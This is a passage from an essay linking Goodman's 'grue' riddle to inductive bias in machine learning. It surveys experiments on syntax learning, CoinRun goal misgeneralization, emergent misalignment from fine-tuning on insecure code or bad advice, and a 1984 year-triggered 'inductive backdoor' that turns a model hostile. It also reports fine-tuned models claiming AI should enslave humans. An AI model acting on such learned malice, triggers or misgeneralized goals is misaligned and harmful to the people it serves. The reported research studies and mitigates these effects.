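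The architecture, meaning the form of the calculation, matters too. With *c* and *s* as inputs, no weights produce the grue rule. That rule requires a positive total for green stones before *t* and blue stones after it, and a negative total for the other two kinds. But each pair of totals adds up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, which would have to be both positive and negative.

The engineer can remove this limit by adding a third input, *c* × *s*. Weights of 8, 8 and −16 (with *b* at −4) then give the grue rule. Both *s* and *c* × *s* are 0 throughout training, so the training data never change their weights. If these weights start at 0, the program projects "green", and if they start at 8 and −16, it projects "grue".

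In practice the engineer would choose *c* because a camera can supply it, so the machines people build would usually project "green". As with human eyes, this is not evidence about the stones.

### Bias as the counterpart of projectibility

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations" (1980) that no learner can generalize from its data alone. In the sticker example, sixteen possible rules assign "sticker" or "no sticker" to the four kinds of stone in the table. The training data settle the first two kinds, which leaves four rules. Two of these assign a sticker to a blue stone examined after *t* and two do not, and the same is true of a green one. A learner that went only by fit with the data would therefore have no reason to predict "sticker" over "no sticker" for either stone.

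Inductive bias is the neutral term for whatever, other than the training data, makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Like projectibility in Goodman's theory, it selects among generalizations that have the same instances. But Goodman called a predicate projectible only if its instances support predictions of further ones, whereas even a program that projects "grue" has an inductive bias. We can therefore learn what a machine will project by measuring its bias, but we need some other way to judge whether those projections are justified.

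In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni turned to statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from examples is reliable, for help with the second question. Sterkenburg explains the theory's central result in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025). A learner picks, from a fixed class of rules, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the class is limited enough and the sample large enough, that rule will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. One measure of a class's limits is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way.

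This guarantee applies equally to green and grue. The classifier that receives *c* and *s* can label at least one set of three kinds of stone in every possible way, but not all four kinds, so its VC dimension is 3. Replacing *c* with *g* leaves the dimension at 3, because the recoding only changes which numbers represent each kind of stone. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. The training data included no stones with *s* = 1, so the guarantee does not cover them.

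When the training data fit several rules, the people who design the algorithm partly determine which one it learns. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson has argued that designers must rely on general standards, such as simplicity, and that their choice of standards depends on social and political values. Sterkenburg replies that they can also rely on beliefs about the subject. His example is a neural network that Yann LeCun's group built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It applies the same detectors for small shapes to every part of the image, because a detector that is useful in one place is likely to be useful in another. The designers chose this bias for accuracy, but they made other choices for convenience, such as using a measure of error that was easy to compute with.

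Sterkenburg also points out that if Hume's sceptic is right and no such belief has an ultimate justification, social values cannot supply one either. That is a good answer to Johnson, but it leaves designers relying, like Norton's chemists, on facts learned by earlier inductions. In today's very large networks the bias is also much harder to design, since it seems to depend partly on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Researchers therefore measure it by experiment. They train the learner on data that fit two rules, then test it on cases where the rules differ.

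### Two rules for asking a question

To turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, English speakers move "do", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A rule that moved the first auxiliary would produce "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" In many simpler sentences the two rules give the same result. Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that would tell the rules apart, yet all of them learn the main-clause rule. He concluded that they have an inborn bias towards rules based on sentence structure.

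In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained neural networks on sentences that fit both rules. In a second task, networks changed verbs from the past tense to the present. A network could make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun, and the training sentences again fit both rules. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the first rule gives "swims" and the second gives "swim". The table gives the median over 100 runs of each design.

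| Design | Questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary | Verbs that agreed with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with location-based attention | 5% | 0% |
| GRU with location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network with content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| Tree-based network | 99% | 94% |

The first three designs read a sentence one word at a time, and "attention" lets a network use earlier words. The tree-based network instead combines words according to a diagram of the sentence's grammar, which the researchers supplied.

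LSTMs and GRUs projected opposite rules for questions, although engineers often treat them as interchangeable. This may be partly because an LSTM stores numbers that can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and so to find the first auxiliary. When McCoy and colleagues confined these numbers to a fixed range, a change that had nothing to do with grammar, the LSTM's score rose from 5% to 43%. The GRU's 78% on the first task does not show a bias towards sentence structure, because a learner with such a bias would not have made every verb agree with the nearest noun, as the GRU did on the second task.

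Only the tree-based network followed grammatical structure in both tasks, and it scored 5% and 7% with diagrams that ignored the grammar. It could also learn the other rules. When the training sentences unambiguously supported moving the first auxiliary, it learned to do so perfectly.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen suggested that human-like generalization may require grammar in the architecture, at least for a learner that has only text. That suggestion looked too strong after Aaron Mueller, Frank, Linzen and others reported in "Coloring the Blank Slate" (2022) that pretraining gives networks of this general type a bias towards grammatical structure. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large body of text, before engineers train the network on a particular task.

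### The same training, a hundred times over

Pretraining does not make the choice of rule predictable. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model pretrained by Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final component. On new sentences of the same sort as the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", the scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

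The low scorers had apparently learned to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first, a shortcut that had worked well enough in training. This resembles the case of the classifier with a third input, where starting weights that the data never changed determined the prediction. But even the best run did only modestly better than guessing, so the hundred runs did not divide neatly into those that learned the shortcut and those that learned what implication is.

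*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the same copies did fall into two groups in another way. We can picture each possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with its training error as the height. The copies that relied on shared words lie in one valley and the more successful ones in another. Both valleys are about equally deep, so moving a copy from one to the other would barely lower its training error.

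### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can affect a program that acts. In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left, avoids enemies and earns points by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained programs on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the programs still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

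"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same points in every training level, so a program that learned the second had learned a rule that fit its data. It was wrong only in that its designers had meant the first. Goodman's emeralds are different, because the next stone's colour does not depend on what anyone meant.

A program can often get the coin without having learned to seek it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline program. The trained program often picked up the coin only because it lay on the way.

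Langosco and colleagues found that the programs went for the coin much more often if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that programs trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level later collected coins from the whole level. Their training data also fitted a rival rule: go to the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise go to the end. Since the data allowed this rule, the programs' inductive bias must have excluded it.

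In another game, the program was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, so a rule about colour and a rule about shape fit the rewards equally well. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. It had projected colour, whereas the toddlers whom Smith and colleagues trained with "zup" and "dax" projected shape.

### From choosing a rule to stating one

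These networks are small and old by current standards, and researchers had to train each one on a new task to observe its bias. A large language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si et al., 2023) applies the method of ambiguous examples to this kind of learning. A prompt might label several film reviews as good or bad, with an exclamation mark at the end of every good one. Since the weights stay fixed, whether the model follows the opinion or the punctuation must depend on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

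In a newer kind of test, the model has to state its hypotheses. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, wrote puzzles with invented nouns so that a model could not rely on prior knowledge. In one puzzle, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The model has to explain why, and the expected answer is "dalpists are rainy".

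One could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. Sun and Saparov count this answer as valid, because it accounts for everything observed, but not as the simplest. Their quality score divides the average number of observations that each proposed hypothesis helps to explain by the same average for the expected answer. Here each of the three hypotheses explains one observation and the expected hypothesis explains three, so the score is 1/3.

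In the easiest puzzles, which had one missing generalization and no subkinds, all the models found the expected answer more than 80% of the time. With several hypotheses and one more level of subkinds, all but one of the models fell below 50% accuracy. A later revision of the paper added OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4. They did better than an older open model, but as the puzzles got larger they often gave valid explanations that were not the simplest.

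Sun and Saparov treat this gap as a failure to follow Occam's razor, but the example suggests that the score penalizes caution as well as complexity. The simplest answer, "Dalpists are rainy", implies that gergits are rainy, although nobody has examined one, while the three-part answer implies nothing about them. The score also depends on the puzzle's vocabulary. If the puzzle had included a word for dalpists that are not gergits, and had said that Amy, Pamela and Jerry were among them, one generalization using that word would have scored as well as the expected answer.

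Some of the models' errors were clear-cut, however. The models sometimes reversed a generalization, proposing that all rompuses are dalpists when the observations supported the claim that all dalpists are rompuses, or added hypotheses that their answer already implied. The newer test's advantage over the 2020 experiments is that a model can produce a rule its examiners had not thought of, but the rule in its answer may not be the one that governs its other predictions.

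### Does pretraining act like entrenchment?

Goodman thought that the past use of words determines what people should project, and a pretrained model has processed an enormous record of that use. The best evidence on how far this comparison holds comes from an older experiment in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on between a million and a billion words. They also used the public version, which had processed about 30 billion.

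Each version then learned to sort sentences into two groups in twenty tasks. The training examples in each task fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and no sentence in the second group had either feature. The researchers then tested each version on sentences with only one of the two features. In some runs, they replaced up to 1% of the training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

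| Words of pretraining | Share of clarifying examples needed before the grammatical rule began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | The change was already under way with none |

In separate tests with unambiguous examples, most versions learned either kind of rule almost perfectly, including many with little pretraining. Those with little pretraining could already detect the grammatical features but did not yet prefer them. *Mini Minds* (2023) reports a similar gap between the results of unambiguous and ambiguous training in later small models.

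A small RoBERTa could recognize a verb ending in "-ing" in the right position, but it needed much more pretraining before it projected that feature instead of "contains the word 'the'". This resembles Goodman's view of "grue", which we can all apply but don't project.

RoBERTa's preferences depend on a different kind of history from Goodman's entrenchment, to which even mistaken projections add. Pretraining hides words in a text and adjusts the network's weights according to how well it predicts them, so it strengthens features that help and weakens those that mislead. Familiarity alone does not make a network favor a feature. "The" is the most common word in English, yet more pretraining made Warstadt and colleagues' networks less inclined to sort sentences by it. Pretraining is therefore closer to a record of successful prediction, which Goodman did not think could separate "green" from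 "grue" before *t*.

Goodman's procedure discards a hypothesis after one observed exception. But the version of RoBERTa pretrained on a million words often kept to the superficial rule even when about a hundred sentences, or 1% of its examples, contradicted it.

Pretraining can't be the only source of a machine's preferences either, since a network must already have some inductive bias to learn anything from its first text. Infants, similarly, expected boxes to be uniform before they could speak. Machines with the same history can also project different hypotheses. McCoy, Min and Linzen's hundred copies of BERT had exactly the same pretraining but disagreed about the doctor and the lawyer. Goodman's rule supports no prediction when the record favours neither hypothesis, but a copy of BERT must still give an answer, which can depend on the order in which it received its examples.

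## What language models generalize from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a language model's weights to fit a set of examples, usually for a single task. The examples do not determine how the model should behave outside that task. Suppose in every example an AI assistant answers a programmer's request with code that contains a hidden security flaw. The narrow rule "write insecure code" fits all the examples, and so does the broad rule "be malicious". The two rules imply different answers to a question about marriage or history, but the data contain no such question.

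The narrow rule is closer in form to "grue" than the broad one is. Stated in full, it is "be harmful in answers about code and harmless in all others", which treats the examined cases differently from the unexamined ones. The broad rule, "be malicious", treats them all alike, as "green" does. Developers who fine-tune a model on one task and expect the rest of its behaviour to stay the same are therefore hoping that it will learn the narrow, grue-like rule.

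There is good reason to hope that a model fine-tuned on harmful answers to one kind of question won't learn to give harmful answers to every question. Its earlier training included many harmless answers to other questions, which are counterexamples to that broad rule. But fine-tuning normally measures error only on the new examples, so the model isn't penalized for contradicting the earlier ones.

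### Insecure code and malicious answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from such data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each paired with an answer that contained only insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. They also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or malicious, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time. Betley and colleagues, who first reported this effect in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

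GPT-4o did not follow the broad rule consistently either, since most of its answers to the eight questions were not misaligned. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also usually still refused openly harmful requests.

In a control experiment, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers. The control also changes which broad rules fit the data. Supplying flawed code for a class is helpful, so the examples no longer support "be malicious".

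Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had been pretrained but not yet trained to be a helpful assistant. It too gave misaligned answers when they put the questions inside a coding task, although they warn that some of these answers were hard to tell apart from insecure code. So the effect does not depend on a model first learning to be a well-behaved assistant.

### Old bird names and a stated year

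In December 2025, Betley and other researchers published "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors", which reports similar effects from harmless data. They fine-tuned a model to call birds by outdated names. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Its training data fitted both "use old names for birds" and "answer as people did in the nineteenth century".

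Another of their experiments is closer to Goodman's example. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. In the first *Terminator* film, set largely in 1984, a robot of the same type is a killer. When a prompt stated that the year was 1984, the fine-tuned model adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of those it had been trained on. The training examples fitted both "be protective" and "be protective, except in 1984, when you should be hostile". The model projected the second rule, which changes at a date, as "grue" does.

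This is probably because the model's pretraining had included text about both films. The switching rule is the better guess for a learner that has to imitate this character. The fishmonger who knows that cooking turns lobsters red also has background knowledge that favours a switching predicate.

The switch depends on the year the prompt states, which may differ from the year the model otherwise treats as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that stating a year in the prompt changed, in 94.6% of cases, the year models gave when asked, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. They did not test models whose goals vary with the year, so the evidence is indirect.

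The comparison with "grue" is an interpretation of these experiments, not one of their findings. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) invokes Goodman directly, but its subject is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. It argues that these examples raise questions like Goodman's for machine learning researchers.

### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

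In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tried to explain why fine-tuning favours the broad rule. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

They first tried to confine the behaviour to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When they cut that share to a twelfth, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

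The researchers succeeded by penalizing changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. They measured these changes with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. With this penalty, the model gave bad advice in up to 65% of its answers to medical questions and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could learn the narrow rule, although ordinary fine-tuning did not lead to it. In effect, the penalty restores the evidence from earlier training that fine-tuning leaves out.

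They then compared the narrow and broad solutions, meaning the changes to the model that training produced with and without the penalty.

- *Efficiency* is the ability to fit the training examples with a small change. The researchers scaled each solution up and down and measured its error on the examples at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest error, and that error was still higher than the broad solution's.
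- *Stability* is resistance to random disturbance. The researchers replaced each learned change *x* with √(1 − ε²) × *x* + ε × *y*, where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. If ε is 0.6, for example, the result keeps 80% of *x* and adds 60% of *y*. At every level of noise, the narrow solution's error rose more.

They also started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical examples. The model returned to the broad solution.

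Surprisingly, a generally malicious model fits examples of bad medical advice better than one trained to be malicious only about medicine. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution must first identify a question as medical, and has a large training error when it fails. Suppose the broad solution gives every training answer a probability of 80%. The narrow one gives 90% to nineteen answers out of twenty, but misclassifies the twentieth question as non-medical and gives its answer 1%. The narrow solution's average probability is higher, at about 86%, but its average error is also higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.22, because the error on each answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability.

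Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. The researcher had not yet tested the suggestion, so the objection remains unanswered. The measures of efficiency and stability explain why training settles on the broad solution, but Soligo, Turner and colleagues do not explain why a pretrained model represents misalignment so efficiently.

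### Changing the instruction but not the answers

Two papers from October 2025, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a way to control what a model learns from a set of answers. In one, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, which the researchers left out when they tested the model. The model then answered in English, but still in capitals. The instruction had stopped it from projecting the Spanish but not the capitals. The same method reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code.

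Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the feature less surprising. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors, as in the classifier that predicted stickers. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, training has to change it a lot, but if the instruction has already raised that probability to 95%, little error remains to correct. This would also explain the result of Betley and colleagues' control, in which the user's request made insecure code the expected answer.

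The other paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, tested a related prediction. If the explanation is right, the more strongly an instruction brings out an unwanted behaviour before training, the better it should prevent the model from learning that behaviour. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. However, three instructions that made a model very sycophantic (inclined to flatter users) did not work well in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds that instructions meant to bring out emergent misalignment often failed to do so at all, perhaps because the models refused to comply.

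The method resembles Jackson's and Godfrey-Smith's treatment of the cooked lobsters, because answers written in Spanish due to an instruction give little reason to expect Spanish without the instruction. The analogy is about what the examples support. Tan and colleagues' explanation does not require the model to reason about why the answers are in Spanish.

A model trained in this way learns a switching rule that is less precise than its designers would like. Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could easily bring back the suppressed behaviour. Even an instruction to write *secure* code could produce misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code.

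*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version in which the training instruction contains an invented word. Three prompts that resembled the instruction raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 on questions like those used in training. The model often still showed misaligned behaviour when told that the instruction did *not* apply, so the presence of the invented word seemed to matter more than whether the model was told to follow the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between the internal states that prompts produced was a better guide than similarity of wording to which prompts would bring a behaviour back. That result covers only two behaviours and one family of models, and it does not show that the internal states cause the behaviour.

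### Replications and doubts

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with different data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts on other subjects. Which models are susceptible is less clear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared twelve models and found a consistent effect only in those with more than 200 billion parameters, and no effect in those with fewer than 70 billion. Betley and colleagues cite work by Turner and others that found the effect in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The studies used different training data and tests, which may explain some of the disagreement.

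The measurements are also open to doubt. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues, from a reading of answers that an automatic judge had classified as misaligned, that many were not. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were equalized, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The effect has appeared in too many settings to be just a scoring error, but its size in any one experiment is not a reliable measure of how far models generalize.

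### Personas or distance from the examples

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model's persona, the pattern of behaviour that makes its answers read as if one sort of character wrote them. A model that has learned the persona of a malicious assistant would give malicious advice about marriage as well as write malicious code.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that each model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context. They fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two original models, four behaviours and 15 instructions placed before the training questions. Models trained to mention goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" also did so in many other contexts, while models trained under some other instructions mostly did so only under the instruction used in training. In general,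 the further an instruction moved a model's internal state from its default before training, the less the behaviour spread afterwards. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one original model and 0.59 for the other.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that similarity to the training examples explains the effect better than a malicious persona. They measured how far 822 prompts lay from the average of the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal states. After fine-tuning, prompts further from this average tended to receive less harmful answers. The average rank correlation across twelve combinations of model and data was −0.73. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the network layer with the strongest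 correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues instructed models to be evil without fine-tuning them. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same four models. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from giving a model an evil persona. But the instructed models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the one at −0.66 was as strong as the same model's correlation after fine-tuning. An instruction is also only one way to produce a persona, so the test does not rule out that fine-tuning produces a persona that weakens with distance from the examples.

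Li and colleagues have stronger evidence against a single representation of misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues had argued that models fine-tuned on different harmful data come to represent misalignment as much the same direction in their internal states. Li and colleagues found similar directions after training on medical and financial advice, but almost no similarity between either of these and the direction after training on insecure code. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3%, so the two misaligned models had apparently learned different things.

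### Simplicity, prior use or natural categories

Soligo and Turner's results seem to favour simplicity, since the broad solution fits the examples with a smaller change to the model. But they measured that change relative to a particular pretrained model, just as Kolmogorov complexity is measured relative to a particular programming language. A rule that needs a small change to one model may need a large change to another. The broad solution also altered the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow solution did, even on medical questions, so it was not simpler in every sense.

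If a general preference for small weights explained why behaviour spreads so broadly, strengthening that preference should make it spread further. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied weight decay, a standard setting that penalizes large weights. After a transformation, the rates of unsafe answers on the training subject and on other subjects had a roughly linear relationship, and changing the weight decay hardly affected its slope. Which layers they trained made more difference. A model processes text through a sequence of layers, and unsafe behaviour generally spread less when they trained only the last three than when they trained only the first three. Sycophancy spread about equally either way. Weight decay is only a crude way to make a network prefer simple rules, but these results suggest that how broadly behaviour spreads depends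 on what the layers already do.

Prior training is therefore the better explanation. Zhao and colleagues' best evidence for this is an experiment in which they added a stage of training before teaching a model to be sycophantic under a "playful" instruction. In the added stage, they used ordinary web text to train the model to respond under that instruction as it did by default. Without this stage, the model's rate of sycophancy was 26 percentage points higher under the playful instruction than under others. With it, the difference was less than 6 points, because the sycophancy had spread much more widely. Extra training alone explains part of this change, since a comparable stage with two unrelated instructions reduced the difference to about 17 points. The rest is still a large effect, and it comes from the model's history with the playful instruction.

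This agrees with Goodman that past practice affects what a learner projects. But as with RoBERTa, the practice is not a record of people's projections. A pretrained model learns which kinds of text occur together, whether or not anyone has a word for the pattern. The fine-tuned model could answer as if it were the nineteenth century because old names for birds occur alongside other signs of that period.

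Natural categories may in turn explain why some kinds of text occur together. A person who deceives a customer about a product is more likely than others to deceive a friend, so malicious statements on different subjects often come from the same people and fictional characters. In Boyd's terms, malice could be a cluster of properties that human motives hold together. A model that projects from bad code to bad advice would then be following a real regularity in its pretraining text, though not the one its developers wanted.

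But the categories that fine-tuned models project do not match malice closely. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey in which experts found emergent misalignment highly unexpected, so if malice is the natural category here, they did not expect models to use it.

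## Would every successful learner find the same categories?

Fine-tuned language models project categories that nobody chose for them, but these models are built alike and trained on much the same text. Learners that differed more might divide the world in other ways. Someone who believes in natural properties, as Lewis did, has reason to expect agreement, because any capable learner should gain by grouping things that really are alike. On Goodman's view, categories depend on a history of use, so a learner with a different history could do just as well with different categories. Neither view strictly implies that learners will agree or disagree, since Lewis could say that some learner had missed the natural properties, and Goodman could trace agreement to a shared history. But Goodman would find it hard to explain agreement between learners that shared nothing except the world.

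### Wentworth's natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses the name "natural abstraction hypothesis" for the claim that such learners would agree. He starts from the fact that most details of a system don't affect things far away from it. A flask of gas contains many molecules, but to predict its pressure tomorrow we need only its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas. To predict distant things, learners of any design should therefore keep the same few summaries and ignore the other details.

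Wentworth and David Lorell later stated conditions under which this must happen. In a long record of rolls of a loaded die, either half alone is enough to work out the die's bias, *L*, approximately. Suppose another learner explains the rolls by a hidden quantity *M*, and that once we know *M*, the first half gives no further information about the second.

1. Given *M*, the two halves are independent of each other.
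2. Each half yields a value for *L*, and the two values always agree.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies.
4. So given *M*, only one value of *L* is possible, and anyone who knows *M* can work out *L*.

The argument applies however the two learners work, provided that both give the same probabilities to all the observations. People who project "green" and people who project "grue" disagree about emeralds first examined after *t*, so the argument could apply to them only if their projections already agreed. Its conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a grue-speaker who knows when a stone was examined can already work out whether it is green, and Goodman never denied that the two vocabularies can be translated into each other.

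### Measuring agreement between networks

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that neural networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a single statistical model of reality. To test this, they compared networks that process pictures with networks that process text.

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
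2. A vision network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a similarity space. A language network does the same with each caption.
3. For each picture, find the ten nearest pictures. For its caption, find the ten nearest captions.
4. Count how many of the ten captions belong to the ten pictures. If three do, the score is 0.3.
5. Average the scores over all the pairs.

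Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, although the scores reached only 0.16, on a scale where identical representations would score 1 and chance gives about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement. Among 78 vision networks, the ones that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

They suggested several causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and a larger network is more likely to find the best of them. They also think networks favour simple solutions. But simplicity may depend on a learner's starting vocabulary, in which case this preference would produce agreement only among learners that start in similar ways.

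Their mathematical argument concerns an ideal learner for which the similarity of two observations is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur close together than chance would predict. If two colours appear together twice as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 2, apart from that constant. A one-to-one recoding of the observations does not change these frequencies, so pictures and words that both recorded every event in full would produce the same similarities. Recoding each stone's colour and date as its grueness and date is also one-to-one, so the ideal learner would end with the same similarities in either vocabulary. The classifier that predicted stickers, by contrast, projected "grue" when its engineer recoded its input. However, before *t* nobody has observed an emerald from after *t* close to anything, so the ideal learner has no frequencies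 from which to calculate which earlier stones it resembles.

### How much of the agreement survives

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures of similarity rise as the lists of numbers get longer, even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer in one network with every layer in the other and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole calculation many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

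The correction greatly affected measures that compare the overall layout of two spaces. For one of these, CKA, the correlation between the score and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the collection. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may both have another car as their nearest neighbour only because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision network and the same model of car for the language network. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the agreement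 score between pictures and text, based on ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language networks, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the agreement between pictures and text held steady.

They also found that among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer go with closer agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the Wikipedia captions were too short and noisy. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with vision models and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 with careful descriptions of the pictures and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Agreement scores between pictures and text rose above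 0.3, still well below the roughly 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. They used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their result restores the trend for broad categories but leaves the objection about fine detail unanswered.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this misalignment to the data, so they expect it to persist even with larger networks.

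These results count against a single shared similarity space. They count less against shared predicates, because two learners can share broad categories like "car" and "green" while disagreeing about which two cars are most alike. If Lewis needed learners to agree only on broad categories, the networks would show some of that agreement.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A more serious difficulty is that networks also learn categories that people do not have. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that networks misclassify. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns in the pictures that do predict the right label. Researchers had mostly regarded the errors as flaws in the networks.

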